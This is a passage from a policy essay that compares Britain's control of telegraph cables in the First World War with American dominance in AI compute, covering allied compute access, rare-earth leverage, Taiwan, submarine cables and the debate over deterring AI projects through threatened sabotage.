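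Building alone is slow. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a typical AI data centre takes 34 months from project approval to first operation in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany, almost 18 months longer than in the United States. Each year of delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, which is more than a doubling of its electricity price would cost. Private companies therefore tend to build where they can get power soonest. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres appear to have less computing power combined than Amazon's single site at New Carlisle, Indiana.

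Europe's data centres would still need American-designed chips. Owning data centres would protect a country from a sudden loss of rented compute, since its installed chips would keep working, but not from a refusal to sell it the next generation of chips. The country would also need a model to run, either its own or an open-weight one. Wachter suggests concentrating on smaller, more efficient models, and doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points is worth the cost of an all-out race.

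Pooling compute would spread the expense among several countries. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to share compute with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. AI Frontiers mentions the Eurofighter, a combat aircraft that several governments funded jointly, as a possible model. Such a group would still have far less compute than the United States, since the EU has only about 5% of the world's AI compute. But it might need only enough to keep hospitals, power grids and armed forces running through a cut-off, much as one independent cable could carry a government's most important messages.

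The same countries also have bargaining power, because American companies depend on Dutch, Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese suppliers and need foreign customers. AI Frontiers suggests that Europe could gain further influence by hosting data centres for American laboratories that are short of compute. This would work only if governments acted together, and they have few arrangements for doing so.

Aligning with other states would be cheaper. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and propose a coalition that would combine its members' land, power, capital and supply chains. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a more demanding version, which would admit countries to the market for advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation.

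The US government has its own reasons to offer access. In 2025, President Trump ordered an export programme to help American firms sell chips, models and services abroad as a package. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, recommended spreading useful AI applications partly to reduce other countries' demand for compute of their own (CNAS, 2025). An ally that accepted the offer would get good technology quickly but find it harder to do without American suppliers later.

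The promise then works only if it is believable, and American practice so far has not made it more so. The Diffusion Rule divided the EU by putting much of its east in the middle tier, which faced limits on chips. War on the Rocks points out that all 24 partners the Department of Energy announced for its Genesis research programme in December 2025 were American. A useful guarantee would at least require notice before a cut-off, and perhaps exempt allied governments. Neither provision existed in June 2026.

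### Has denial driven friends away?

Allies have not left the American system, but they are talking much more seriously about reducing their dependence on it. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says the June restrictions started some of those discussions. It also notes that Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does. Allies who want to leave therefore have an easier alternative than any cable customer had in 1900, because instead of building their own model they can download a Chinese one that American export controls can't reach.

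The European Commission published Europe's largest plan nine days before the shutdown, so it can't be a response to it. The plan calls for €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, cloud services, data centres and software, and would triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The Commission has not decided where the money will come from. Only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control, and one critic said that American pressure had weakened the plan.

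Even if building increased, it would be hard to tell how much of the increase the shutdown caused, because European governments had already begun to worry about American tariffs and threats to Greenland. There has also been little time for any effect to appear. At the speed Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate, a German data centre approved in December 2026 would open in mid-2030.

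## Cable cutting, interception and workarounds in the First World War

Britain entered the First World War on 4 August 1914. The next day it cut Germany's main overseas cables, including those Germany had laid to escape British control. For the rest of the war Germany had to find other ways to reach the Americas and its colonies, and British codebreakers read much of what it sent.

### The plans of 1904 and 1911

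The official memorandum of 1904 dealt with protecting British cables as well as destroying an enemy's. As war with Germany looked increasingly likely, a sub-committee of the Committee of Imperial Defence, the government's main body for military planning, studied both problems again in *Submarine cable communications in time of war* (1911).

The planners thought Britain would be almost impossible to isolate. Bruton's *British cable telegraphy in World War One* reports their estimate that an enemy would have to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain, 15 to isolate Canada and five to isolate South Africa. Germany's position was closer to South Africa's, because it had only five main cables through the Channel.

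Britain's own weak point was its cables to continental Europe. The Committee of Imperial Defence's *Telegraph Communications in Time of War* quotes the sub-committee's warning that they were liable to interruption. The sub-committee wanted a wireless link with Norway as a backup, and a letter from the General Post Office (1913) shows officials considering another with Russia.

The Naval Submarine League's *German Special Submarine Operations During WW I* describes how Britain divided the work. The Post Office, which ran the cable ships, agreed with the Royal Navy to cut the five Channel cables. The army was to guard the landing sites of British cables. The Eastern group agreed to store spare cable and keep repair ships around the empire.

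According to Fairclough (2020), in *The Ethical Challenge of Information Warfare*, Britain hoped that cutting Germany's cables would stop it from commanding its forces overseas, finding new allies and using foreign financial markets. Cox (2016), in *Zimmerman Telegram*, adds that Britain also meant to push German messages onto wireless or onto other routes where it could intercept them. But Britain had made little preparation for reading those messages. The Admiralty set up its codebreaking office, later known as Room 40, only after the war had begun.

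### Thirteen months of cutting

On 5 August the civilian cable ship *Alert* sailed from Dover and dragged the seabed for five cables that connected Germany with France, Spain, Tenerife and the Azores, and through the Azores with New York. The crew hauled the cables on deck and cut them. In the following weeks, Britain cut six more cables that ran between Britain and Germany.

An extract from Anirudh Suri's *The Great Tech Game* on Scroll.in suggests that Britain encouraged other countries to lay cables in and around its territory so that it could control them in wartime. Geography alone may explain why Germany's cables passed so close to Britain. They started at Emden on the North Sea and could reach the Atlantic only through the Channel or by a much longer route north of Scotland.

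The rest of the German network took longer to destroy. In the Pacific, it depended on the island of Yap, where cables from Shanghai, Guam and the Dutch East Indies met. British warships destroyed the wireless station there on 12 August, according to Bruton, and Britain's ally Japan later shut down the cable station. In Africa, British forces captured or destroyed German radio stations one after another until May 1915.

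Britain was more cautious with neutral countries, first asking them to stop Germany from using cables and radio stations on their territory. The United States and Liberia acted, but Spain, Portugal and Brazil did not, so Britain cut the German cables there without their consent. In September 1915, thirteen months after the *Alert* left Dover, the cable ship *Transmitter* cut the line from Liberia to Brazil off Monrovia.

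By then Germany had no cable of its own to the Americas or to its colonies. It could still telegraph its European allies over land, but sending orders, money or news across an ocean had become slow and unreliable. In 1917 Britain took over one of the two German cables to New York, and France received the other.

### German messages by radio

Germany's most obvious alternative was radio. Headrick, in a passage quoted in Scroll.in's extract, argues that all the great powers had helped to develop radio before the war because they hoped to stop depending on foreign cables. Germany had a powerful station at Nauen, near Berlin, which cable ships could not disable. It could send news abroad and coded orders to ships and colonies, as long as they had stations to receive them.

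Anyone with a good receiver could listen to wireless messages. The Marconi Company let British censors monitor all messages through its long-distance stations and passed suspicious ones to Room 40. It did so without payment, and in the summer of 1915 its general manager complained that "not one penny-piece has yet been refunded to us." Once the codebreakers there knew a code, they could read messages from Nauen almost as easily as their German recipients could.

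Radio also needed a station at the other end. A German-owned station at Sayville, on Long Island, could receive signals from Nauen, but the American government censored it and would pass on coded messages only if it had the codebook. In 1916 Germany tried to solve this problem by building a worldwide radio network, with large stations in China, Mexico and Argentina.

Fairclough describes how Britain stopped Germany from establishing a worldwide radio service. Japan helped put pressure on China, which allowed no new station. Mexico refused to act, so a Royal Navy captain secretly destroyed the vacuum tubes that a new station in Mexico City needed to amplify the signal from Nauen. Radio let Germany communicate without undersea cables, but a worldwide service still depended on a few stations in foreign countries.

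### Borrowing neutral cables

Germany's other workarounds used the diplomatic privileges of neutral countries. The Swedish government sent German messages to and from the Americas among its own coded telegrams. But Sweden had no independent cable across the Atlantic, so these telegrams passed through British hands. After Britain complained in 1915, Sweden stopped sending German messages directly to Washington but kept sending them through Buenos Aires. When Room 40 noticed, Britain let the arrangement continue, probably because reading the messages was more useful than stopping them.

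Germany eventually lost its radio station in Argentina as well, because of its use of the Swedish channel. In 1917 Britain gave the United States embarrassing telegrams that Germany's envoy in Buenos Aires had sent through the channel, and the Americans published them. Argentina's relations with Germany quickly deteriorated, and the station was soon dismantled.

The United States provided another route. President Wilson hoped to negotiate a peace, so he let Germany exchange coded messages with its ambassador in Washington through American diplomatic channels. The Germans handed their messages to the American embassy in Berlin, which telegraphed them to Washington via Copenhagen and London. American diplomats could not read the German code, so they had to trust that the messages were about peace. The British could copy everything that passed through London, including the Americans' own telegrams.

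Germany had one way to send messages that Britain could not read. The *Deutschland*, an unarmed cargo submarine, made two round trips to the United States in 1916 and could carry letters under the blockade. But each crossing took weeks, which was too slow for urgent messages.

### The Zimmermann telegram

Germany had such a message to send in January 1917. Its leaders had decided to begin unrestricted submarine warfare on 1 February, attacking any ship in the waters around Britain without warning, including neutral ones. They knew this might bring the United States into the war, so Arthur Zimmermann, the foreign minister, proposed an alliance to Mexico. If the United States joined the Allies, Mexico would attack it, with German support for recovering Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. Mexico would also invite Japan to change sides.

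Boghardt, in *The Zimmermann Telegram*, traces this plan to Hans Arthur von Kemnitz, a minor official in the German foreign office. He argues that it went ahead mainly because senior officials were not supervising their staff properly, and that it did not result from a long-term strategy.

Zimmermann considered sending the proposal by submarine, but it would have arrived too late. On 16 January his office gave it to the American embassy as one of Germany's coded messages for Washington. The American government transmitted it without knowing that it offered to help Mexico take three American states. Bernstorff, the German ambassador in Washington, received the message on 19 January and forwarded it to Mexico City as a commercial telegram through Western Union.

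Room 40 already had a copy of the first message, taken as it passed through Britain. German diplomatic codes replaced words and phrases with numbers from a codebook. A codebreaker without the book had to work out what each number meant by comparing many messages. This message was in a fairly new code, and at first Nigel de Grey and his colleagues could read only parts of it. They could see that Germany was proposing an alliance with Mexico, but many details were missing.

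The German legation in Mexico did not have the new codebook, so Bernstorff's staff had to re-encode the telegram in an older code that Room 40 knew much better. A clerk spelled out "Arizona" in four pieces because the older codebook had no number for it. Once the British had a copy of the re-encoded telegram, they could read the whole proposal.

### Hiding the source

Captain William Reginald Hall, the director of British naval intelligence, had two secrets to keep. If the Germans learned that he could read their codes, they would change them. If the Americans learned how he had first seen the telegram, they would know that Britain was spying on their diplomatic messages.

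The second version helped him with both problems. A British agent had obtained it from the telegraph office in Mexico City, and it differed from the first version in its code, date and heading. According to the US Department of Defense's *The Zimmermann Telegram*, Britain could use it to convince the Americans that the leak was in Mexico and lead the Germans to suspect the same.

Britain waited more than two weeks before telling the Americans. The submarine campaign had begun, and the United States had broken off diplomatic relations with Germany, so the British hoped they would not need the telegram. But Wilson did not ask for war. On 22 February, the British showed the telegram to Walter Page, the American ambassador in London, and told him the story about Mexico. Fairclough adds that the foreign secretary, Arthur Balfour, exaggerated the German threat in Mexico to put more pressure on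 Wilson.

The Americans still needed proof they could use in public. They found Bernstorff's telegram in Western Union's files, and de Grey decoded it with a member of the American embassy in London. Washington could then vouch for the telegram without mentioning Room 40. The story appeared in American newspapers on 1 March. According to *The Zimmermann telegram and Room 40* (2017), on a British government history blog, some readers thought the telegram was Allied propaganda until Zimmermann admitted writing it.

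On 2 April Wilson asked Congress to declare war. He called the telegram "eloquent evidence" that Germany meant to stir up enemies on America's doorstep. The United States entered the war four days later.

### How much the telegram changed

People who handled the telegram were sure it had been decisive. Robert Lansing, the American secretary of state, wrote that its publication assured American entry into the war, and Hall thought war had become inevitable. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, believed that no other decoded message had "such enormous consequences".

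Hall is a poor witness, though, because he had every reason to play up his success. He also spread false stories about how he achieved it. Boghardt points out that Barbara Tuchman repeated some of them in her 1958 book on the telegram because the intelligence records that disprove them were still secret.

Boghardt thinks few historians would now say that the telegram alone brought the United States into the war, though most would count it among the causes. Fairclough gives more weight to German attacks on American merchant ships. The dates support him, because Wilson waited a month after newspapers published the telegram before asking Congress to declare war, and in the middle of that month German submarines sank three American ships in quick succession.

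The submarine campaign would probably have brought the United States into the war without the telegram, though perhaps weeks or months later and with more opposition at home. Americans in the South-West, for example, lived far from the submarines but close to Mexico. Even a short delay could have mattered to the Allies, who depended heavily on American supplies and credit.

This result required both British interception and a German foreign minister who made a reckless proposal, sent it through the country it threatened, and then admitted to it. An intelligence service cannot count on having such an opponent, but control of the cables put Britain in a position to benefit when one appeared.

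Britain had also left Germany some routes across the Atlantic. If it had somehow closed them all, it would have had no telegram to publish. Each route a network owner closes to an enemy leaves the owner fewer of the enemy's messages to read.

### Germany's attacks on Allied cables

Germany struck back first in the Baltic, where the British fleet could not easily interfere. In the autumn of 1914 its warships attacked cables linking Russia with Denmark, Britain and France. In the Black Sea, the German battlecruiser *Goeben* cut the cable from Sevastopol to Varna. These attacks bore out the 1911 planners' worries about the European cables and left Russia without a direct cable to either of its main allies, just when the three countries were trying to coordinate their attacks on Germany.

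Further from home, German cruisers raided isolated island stations. In September 1914 one of them cut the Pacific cable at Fanning Island, on the new All Red Line. Australia could still reach London by the older cables through Asia. The Pacific cable's supporters had feared that those older cables would be the ones cut, but paying for a second route still proved worthwhile within weeks of the war's start.

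The staff of the cable station in the Cocos Islands, in the Indian Ocean, had asked for military protection but received none, so they laid a fake cable. When the cruiser *Emden* arrived in November, its landing party cut the fake, according to Bruton, and the station was able to keep working. The staff had also sent a radio warning, which revealed the ship's position and brought the Australian cruiser *Sydney* in time to destroy the *Emden*.

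Germany soon had no cruisers left to send to distant oceans, so it turned to submarines to cut cables. According to the Naval Submarine League, a submerged submarine moved slowly, three to six metres above the seabed, trailing a hook on a wire rope. An engineer watched a gauge that measured the pull on the rope. When the hook caught something, a cutting device was supposed to slice through it. The first attacks, in 1915, were in shallow parts of the North Sea and the Adriatic, at depths of up to about 73 metres. One crew training near an Austro-Hungarian naval base accidentally cut a cable belonging to Germany's ally.

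The German navy used large submarines designed to carry cargo, including the *Deutschland*, to reach the Atlantic cables. Commanders of the main fleet objected that the task was technically too difficult and would take submarines away from sinking ships, but they lost the argument. In 1918 submarines attacked cables off Spain, Portugal and West Africa, and on 28 May one of them cut two cables off New York.

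But the commanders had a point. A crew often could not tell whether it had cut a cable, damaged it or dragged it along the bottom. One submarine lost both its hooks off the Azores and had to give up. Another, *U-154*, arranged by radio to meet a second submarine in May 1918. Room 40 read the message, and a British submarine waited at the meeting place and sank *U-154*. Germany had too few secure ways to send messages to keep its attack on British communications secret.

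### Did the attacks work?

Historians disagree about how serious the damage was. Bruton describes the British network as essentially uninterrupted throughout the war, and the Naval Submarine League calls the submarine attacks pinpricks. But Porcellacchia and colleagues say the attacks became increasingly effective, and that diplomatic, military and commercial messages had to compete for shrinking capacity across the Atlantic.

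These accounts are easier to reconcile if one distinguishes between whether Britain stayed connected and how much traffic its cables could carry. The Germans never came close to isolating Britain, and repair ships could mend most of the cables they cut. But after 1917 the Atlantic cables also had to serve an American army in France. They had so little spare capacity that losing even one or two for a few weeks would have caused long delays. The extra traffic probably contributed more to the delays than the submarines did.

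In early 1918 the shortage was serious enough for the American army to consider sending messages without encryption, because a cable could carry more plain text than code in the same time. The army's chief signal officer doubted the common belief that undersea cables could not be tapped, and paid the telephone company AT&T to try. Its engineers raised a working cable, put an induction sleeve around it and read the messages without the operators on shore noticing, so the army kept using code.

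According to the Naval Submarine League's account, Winkler suggests in *Nexus*, a history of American strategic communications in the war, that Germany might have done more harm by attacking cable repair ships than by attacking cables. These ships were scarce, hard to replace and almost motionless while they worked. The British Admiralty understood the danger and regularly gave its cable ships escorts.

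### What Britain gained from control

Britain's control of the cables gave it a great deal of intelligence and a strong influence over what Americans heard about the war. British accounts could reach New York by cable within hours, while Germany had to rely on radio and whatever the censors let through. Control also helped the naval blockade, because German buyers who could not send telegrams found it much harder to order goods or arrange payment.

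Fairclough goes too far in arguing that the blockade of information prevented Germany from winning the support of other states. The Ottoman Empire joined Germany's side in 1914 and Bulgaria in 1915, after negotiations that needed no ocean cable. In German East Africa, a small force with hardly any contact with Berlin kept fighting until after the armistice. Losing its cables weakened Germany overseas, but the war's main battles were in Europe, where German commanders had their own telegraph lines.

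Britain had a near-monopoly over Germany's fast communications with other continents, but it still needed more than four years, a naval blockade and several powerful allies to win the war.

Britain's control of the cables also caused resentment in neutral countries. American companies had to send most of their European telegrams past British censors, who delayed some and stopped others, and many suspected the censors of passing trade secrets to British competitors. In July 1916, relying partly on intercepted messages, Britain blacklisted more than 80 American firms that it accused of dealing with the enemy. Wilson told a close adviser that the blacklist was the last straw. Censorship during the Boer War had caused similar complaints, but this time they came from the country with the world's largest economy.

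The United States, the ally Britain most needed, joined the war less than a year later, partly because of how Britain had used its cable network. The alliance did not remove the grievance, and American officials had reason not to depend on that network again. They had seen Britain cut Germany off in a day, and their own army had then run short of cable capacity when German submarines began their attacks. Porcellacchia and colleagues, citing Winkler, conclude that this experience led the United States to invest heavily in its own cables and radio.

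## How rivals can strike back at an AI leader

Germany's attacks on cables in the First World War never came close to isolating Britain, but China could do more harm to American AI. It refines most of the rare metals that chipmakers and their suppliers need, and the factories that make most American AI chips are less than 200 kilometres from its coast. Other hostile states could damage the submarine cables that carry AI services abroad. Some strategists also expect any state that fears an American monopoly in AI to threaten American data centres.

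### Rare earths for chips

Rare earths are 17 metals used in strong magnets, polishing powders and many other products. They are not especially scarce in the ground, but refining them is difficult and polluting, and China does most of it. According to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), China has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips. It supplies only a small share, though more than 5%, of all the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy. A country can therefore have a lot of power over an industry while selling it very little.

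China has restricted mineral exports in response to American chip controls since at least December 2024. The day after the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory that month, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them. Officials issued the licences slowly, and within weeks some carmakers had to stop production lines.

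The United States retaliated by restricting chip-design software, but lifted that restriction in early July after China agreed to speed up the licences. Later that month it let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 to China. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the H20 decision was part of the bargain over magnets. Nvidia had also lobbied hard for it, so the bargain may not fully explain the decision.

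The next exchange gives clearer evidence of China's leverage. In September 2025 Washington extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. China responded in October with much wider export rules. These covered even foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and required case-by-case review of rare-earth sales for advanced chips. At the end of that month Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, and each side suspended its new rules for a year. The United States had given up a significant technology control about a month after introducing it.

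The truce was about to expire when the Nvidia affair began. On 9 November 2026 China extended its pause on the rare-earth rules by two months (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). A week later the United States announced its rule against renting compute to Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States enforced the rule (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). Another deadline in the minerals truce was approaching (Stan, 2026, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*), so China could have retaliated simply by letting a pause run out.

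Instead, China also extended the pause on gallium, germanium and antimony. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) explains that Beijing is waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule, and that Xi wants stable relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027. China may also be saving its leverage for a more serious dispute. The threat of retaliation can work even if China never carries it out, and Rhodium Group expects fear of it to help keep Washington from fully committing to strict controls.

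### Why mineral leverage may not last

Withholding minerals, like withholding cable service, has the drawback of showing every customer that it needs another supplier. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) finds that the American chip industry can't realistically become self-sufficient, but could greatly reduce China's leverage with mineral reserves, some new factories, and second suppliers whose products chipmakers have tested in advance. The testing matters because a chipmaker can't safely switch to an untried material in the middle of production.

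New mines and refineries also need customers. China can produce so much, so cheaply, that a competitor may go bankrupt once Chinese exports resume. Goujon and colleagues suggest that allied countries set aside part of their market for suppliers outside China, which would let those firms grow large enough to invest. Buyers would have to pay higher prices even when China was selling freely.

Japan has had longer than any other country to reduce its reliance on Chinese rare earths. After China held up shipments in 2010, Japan financed an Australian producer and built up reserves, but it still buys most of its rare earths from China. If the United States moves at the same speed, China's leverage will last well into the 2030s. However, American spending on the problem is now much larger, and a rare-earth refinery is far easier to copy than TSMC's best factory.

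China could also withhold more ordinary products. It makes about half of the world's printed circuit boards, which hold and connect chips. AI chips are useless without them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) warns that losing China's boards would probably shut down American electronics manufacturing in several sectors, including defence. But China would lose a great deal of export income by refusing to sell boards, whereas it earns so little from rare earths that it can afford to withhold them.

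### Who would lose more from a chip shock

China depends on imported chips even more than the United States does. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks to chip supply. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and modelled both a disruption in Taiwan and an economic decoupling.

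Economists use such tables because most chips reach their users inside other goods. The standard calculation adds up the chips at every stage of production:

total chip content = d + dA + dA² + … = d(I − A)⁻¹

Here d lists what each industry spends directly on chips per dollar of its output, A lists what each spends on other industries' products, and I is the identity matrix, which works like the number 1 in matrix multiplication. Suppose a carmaker spends two cents per dollar of output on chips and ten cents on electronic parts, and chips make up a fifth of the value of those parts. Each dollar of its output then contains four cents' worth of chips, two bought directly and two inside the parts. Later terms add chips from further back in the supply chain. An analyst can then model a cut in supply from Taiwan and estimate how much production in each country depends on it.

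China probably does worse in this calculation because so many of its factories put foreign chips into phones, computers and machines. The quality of the data matters because many official tables combine chips with all other electronics. *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, an OECD paper, uses newer tables that separate them.

The method normally assumes that each industry keeps buying inputs in the same proportions, so it can't easily show how firms would use up stocks, redesign products or find other suppliers. Bloomberg Economics used a similar method to model a Taiwan crisis, as The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 trillion cost of war over Taiwan* describes. Replacement supplies and stocks were among the model's main uncertainties.

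A newer Bloomberg model, published in Insurance Journal (2026), estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cut China's output by 11% in the first year and America's by 6.6%, making China's loss about 1.7 times as large. The model includes damage to trade and financial markets as well as the loss of chips, so the ratio need not match Epoch AI's. But both estimates imply that China would lose more than the United States in a crisis that it started.

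These figures cover whole economies, but the position in AI is almost the reverse. In January 2026, 94% of American imports of graphics processors, the type of chip that does most AI work, came from Taiwan, according to the consultancy Chmura. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* concludes that a conflict in Taiwan would threaten the future of the American AI industry. Huawei, by contrast, gets most of its new processors from SMIC, a chipmaker on the Chinese mainland. If the Chinese government cared mainly about the AI race, it might therefore see an advantage in a crisis over Taiwan, even one that made China poorer.

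That advantage would be small at first. The United States has roughly 14 million H100-equivalents on its territory and China about 1.8 million, and Chinese factories are on course to add about 1.1 million in 2026. If Taiwan made no chips for a year and the United States got none from elsewhere, the American lead would shrink from about 8 to 1 to about 5 to 1. China would need several such years to catch up, and during that time American, Korean and Japanese factories would be trying to replace Taiwan's output.

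The economic cost gives both sides a reason to avoid a war. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) raises the possibility that the world's dependence on ASML's lithography machines could help deter one. The Council on Foreign Relations wants Washington to make the business case for Taiwan's stability to Beijing as well as at home. That case gets weaker as each country builds its own chip factories. If China no longer needed Taiwan's chips, a war would cost it less, so American controls that push China towards self-sufficiency could make Taiwan less safe.

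### What the war with Iran put at risk

Iran can't compete with the United States in AI, but the war of 2026 showed that a much weaker state can threaten the expansion of AI infrastructure. In April, Epoch AI judged that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably would not derail the worldwide buildout of compute. But it could slow the expansion of data centres and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

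The Gulf states invest in AI companies and host data centres. The huge data centres planned in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia would be within range of Iranian missiles and drones. Insurance could pay for the damage, but replacing tens of thousands of scarce chips could still take a long time. Gulf governments that need money for defence or to replace lost oil income may also have less to invest in American AI companies.

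The strait also matters to chip factories because Qatar ships natural gas and helium through it, and chipmakers use helium for cooling during production. Taiwan imports nearly all of its energy, and Chmura warned that the island faced looming shortages of energy and helium. A conflict thousands of kilometres away could therefore disrupt the main source of American AI chips even if no one attacks Taiwan.

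### Losing the cables without losing the compute

Cutting one modern submarine cable does almost no harm because operators reroute the data, but cutting many in the same place is far more serious. Porcellacchia and colleagues estimate that losing 15 cables in the English Channel or off the American east coast would disrupt 20% to 25% of the world's data flows.

They reached this figure by reconstructing the 2023 network, including the routes of seabed cables and the land lines that connect them. Their model sends each flow of data along the cheapest path. When they remove some cables, the data take longer routes and slow the traffic already there, so the model recalculates every path until the routes stop changing. They checked its predictions against measured delays and records of the routes data took. The busiest area in the model, measuring two degrees of latitude by two of longitude,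 carries 8.2% of global traffic.

Satellites could replace very little of the capacity of undersea cables. One new cable can carry more than 500 terabits a second, more than all 7,000 of SpaceX's satellites combined could carry in 2025. Taiwan depends on 14 international cables. Porcellacchia and colleagues find that if Taiwan lost them all, it would suffer severe losses even with full access to SpaceX's Starlink service, which it does not have.

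Frazier (2026), in *Deterring Cable Sabotage in the AI Era*, argues that the cable system limits how far American AI can grow, and quotes a Meta executive who called data centres without cables "really expensive warehouses". The remark is true of a data centre in the Gulf that serves customers in Europe, but much less true of one in Texas, which reaches American laboratories and customers over land and could keep training models even if every transatlantic cable failed.

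Cutting submarine cables would mainly hurt the leader's customers abroad, and so reduce the leader's income. Those customers might keep some service, because written questions and answers need little capacity and operators could give them priority on the surviving cables. A country with its own data centres and an open-weight model could keep using AI without the cables. China would also have to consider its own companies, which rent over a million H100-equivalents outside China and reach many of them by submarine cable.

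### A threat to sabotage the leader's AI

Cutting cables would leave American compute almost intact, so a rival that feared an AI monopoly might want to attack the AI project itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of such attacks as a deterrent, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

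Major powers could deter one another from using AI to gain dominance over everyone else by threatening sabotage. Each would watch for signs of such an attempt and make clear that it would not allow one. If a rival continued, it would disable the rival's project, probably by a covert cyberattack and, as a last resort, by a strike on data centres. Since all of them would expect this response, none would make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already in roughly this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

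They also propose measures to keep the threat from leading to war. Governments would say in advance which projects they considered dangerous, build large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the hope behind the plan, which is that the world might put off building superintelligence if states can detect and deter each other's attempts.

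For the threat to work, several things have to go right at once:

chance of stopping the project = chance of detecting it × chance that the rival acts × chance that the attack works

If these chances were 80%, 50% and 70%, the leader would face only a 28% chance of being stopped. These invented numbers illustrate how moderate doubts at each stage can combine to make the threat weak. A government that expected permanent dominance might well accept that risk.

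### Can rivals see it coming?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than the proposal assumes. Satellite images let Epoch AI estimate how many chips Huawei has at Horinger, but they don't show what the chips are used for. The same building can serve chatbot users one week and train a dangerous model the next. An important advance may also come from a better algorithm, which needs no new building.

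Such uncertainty could lead a state to miss the project it most needed to stop, or to misread the evidence and attack an ordinary one. Spies inside a laboratory could learn more than satellite images show, but their government might struggle to prove their claims to anyone else.

Rivals may not even have a clear moment to act. Rhodium Group describes AI self-improvement as a spectrum, since laboratories have used AI in parts of its own development for years. The obvious place to draw a line is full recursive self-improvement, which needs no human help, but a leader could approach it in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war.

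### Could an attack succeed, and would anyone dare?

A leader can also make its compute harder to disable by spreading it out. Even Colossus 2, the largest American site, has less than a tenth of the country's compute. A rival might have to disable many sites at about the same time to stop a determined national project. Sabotage aimed at a company's software or staff could affect several sites at once, but the damage might be easier to repair.

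Any attack would probably only delay the leader. Huawei took 20 months to go from clearing the land at Horinger to opening its first hall there. A delay that long could be decisive if the leader were only months from a breakthrough. Otherwise, the leader would rebuild with better defences and have a strong reason to retaliate.

*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a LessWrong post, objects mainly that the strategy risks war. It argues that the strategy has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever the two sides choose, at least one could do better by changing only its own choice. The leader would gain by hiding its project if it thought the rival was holding back, and the rival would gain by striking early if it thought the leader was hiding something. The post concludes that this uncertainty would make miscalculation more likely.

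Nuclear deterrence has a similar problem, since carrying out the final threat would be irrational, and it has held anyway. But a nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim retaliates after suffering it. Under the proposal for AI, a state would have to strike first, perhaps at a nuclear-armed country, over something that had not happened yet.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that states would threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so the useful question is how to make those threats more stable. This is a good answer to critics who fear that the proposal would create a new danger, but it doesn't show that the threats would be believed or that a government would recognise the right moment to carry them out.

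The record so far gives their prediction little support. Germany resented British control of the cables for 15 years before the First World War, but it responded by building its own cables and did not attack British ones in peacetime. China has responded to American chip controls with factories, smuggling and export licences for minerals. But neither country believed that its rival's lead was about to threaten its survival. A government that did believe this might behave very differently, and the proposal only needs to deter governments of that kind.

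### Repair and naval reach

Attacking infrastructure cost less than defending it in 1914, and it still does. Frazier notes that American law sets a fine of only $5,000 for deliberately breaking a submarine cable. Guarding thousands of kilometres of seabed is very expensive, and he thinks underwater drones will make attacks even cheaper. But Germany's cheap attacks did not win it the cable war, because Britain had spare cables, repair ships, and a navy that could hunt the attackers.

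Spare cables remain the best protection. In 1911, planners thought an enemy would need to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain, and by 2023 Britain had 60. Frazier reports that users hardly noticed when two cables broke in the Baltic in recent years, but damage off Côte d'Ivoire slowed the internet for many people across Africa.

Repair is a greater weakness. About 70 ships worldwide can mend cables, and only about 20 of those specialise in repairs. In 1900 there were 43 cable ships. The average repair took 78 days in 2022 and 32 in 2025, but it could take far longer in wartime. Porcellacchia and colleagues note that repairs can be impossible in a war zone such as the Strait of Hormuz, and an industry observer cited by Frazier expects repair ships to need military escorts, as British ones did in the First World War. Frazier wants the United States and its allies to build ten more ships, but each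 could take up to five years.

Naval power protected Britain's whole cable business, including the factories on the Thames, but it gives the United States less protection in AI. Data centres in the United States are well out of reach of most conventional attacks, and anyone who bombed them would risk nuclear war. TSMC's factories in Taiwan are much more exposed. The US Navy might be able to defeat an invasion, but it could not guarantee that the factories, their power supply and their skilled workers would survive the fighting.

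## How radio and American competition ended the British lead

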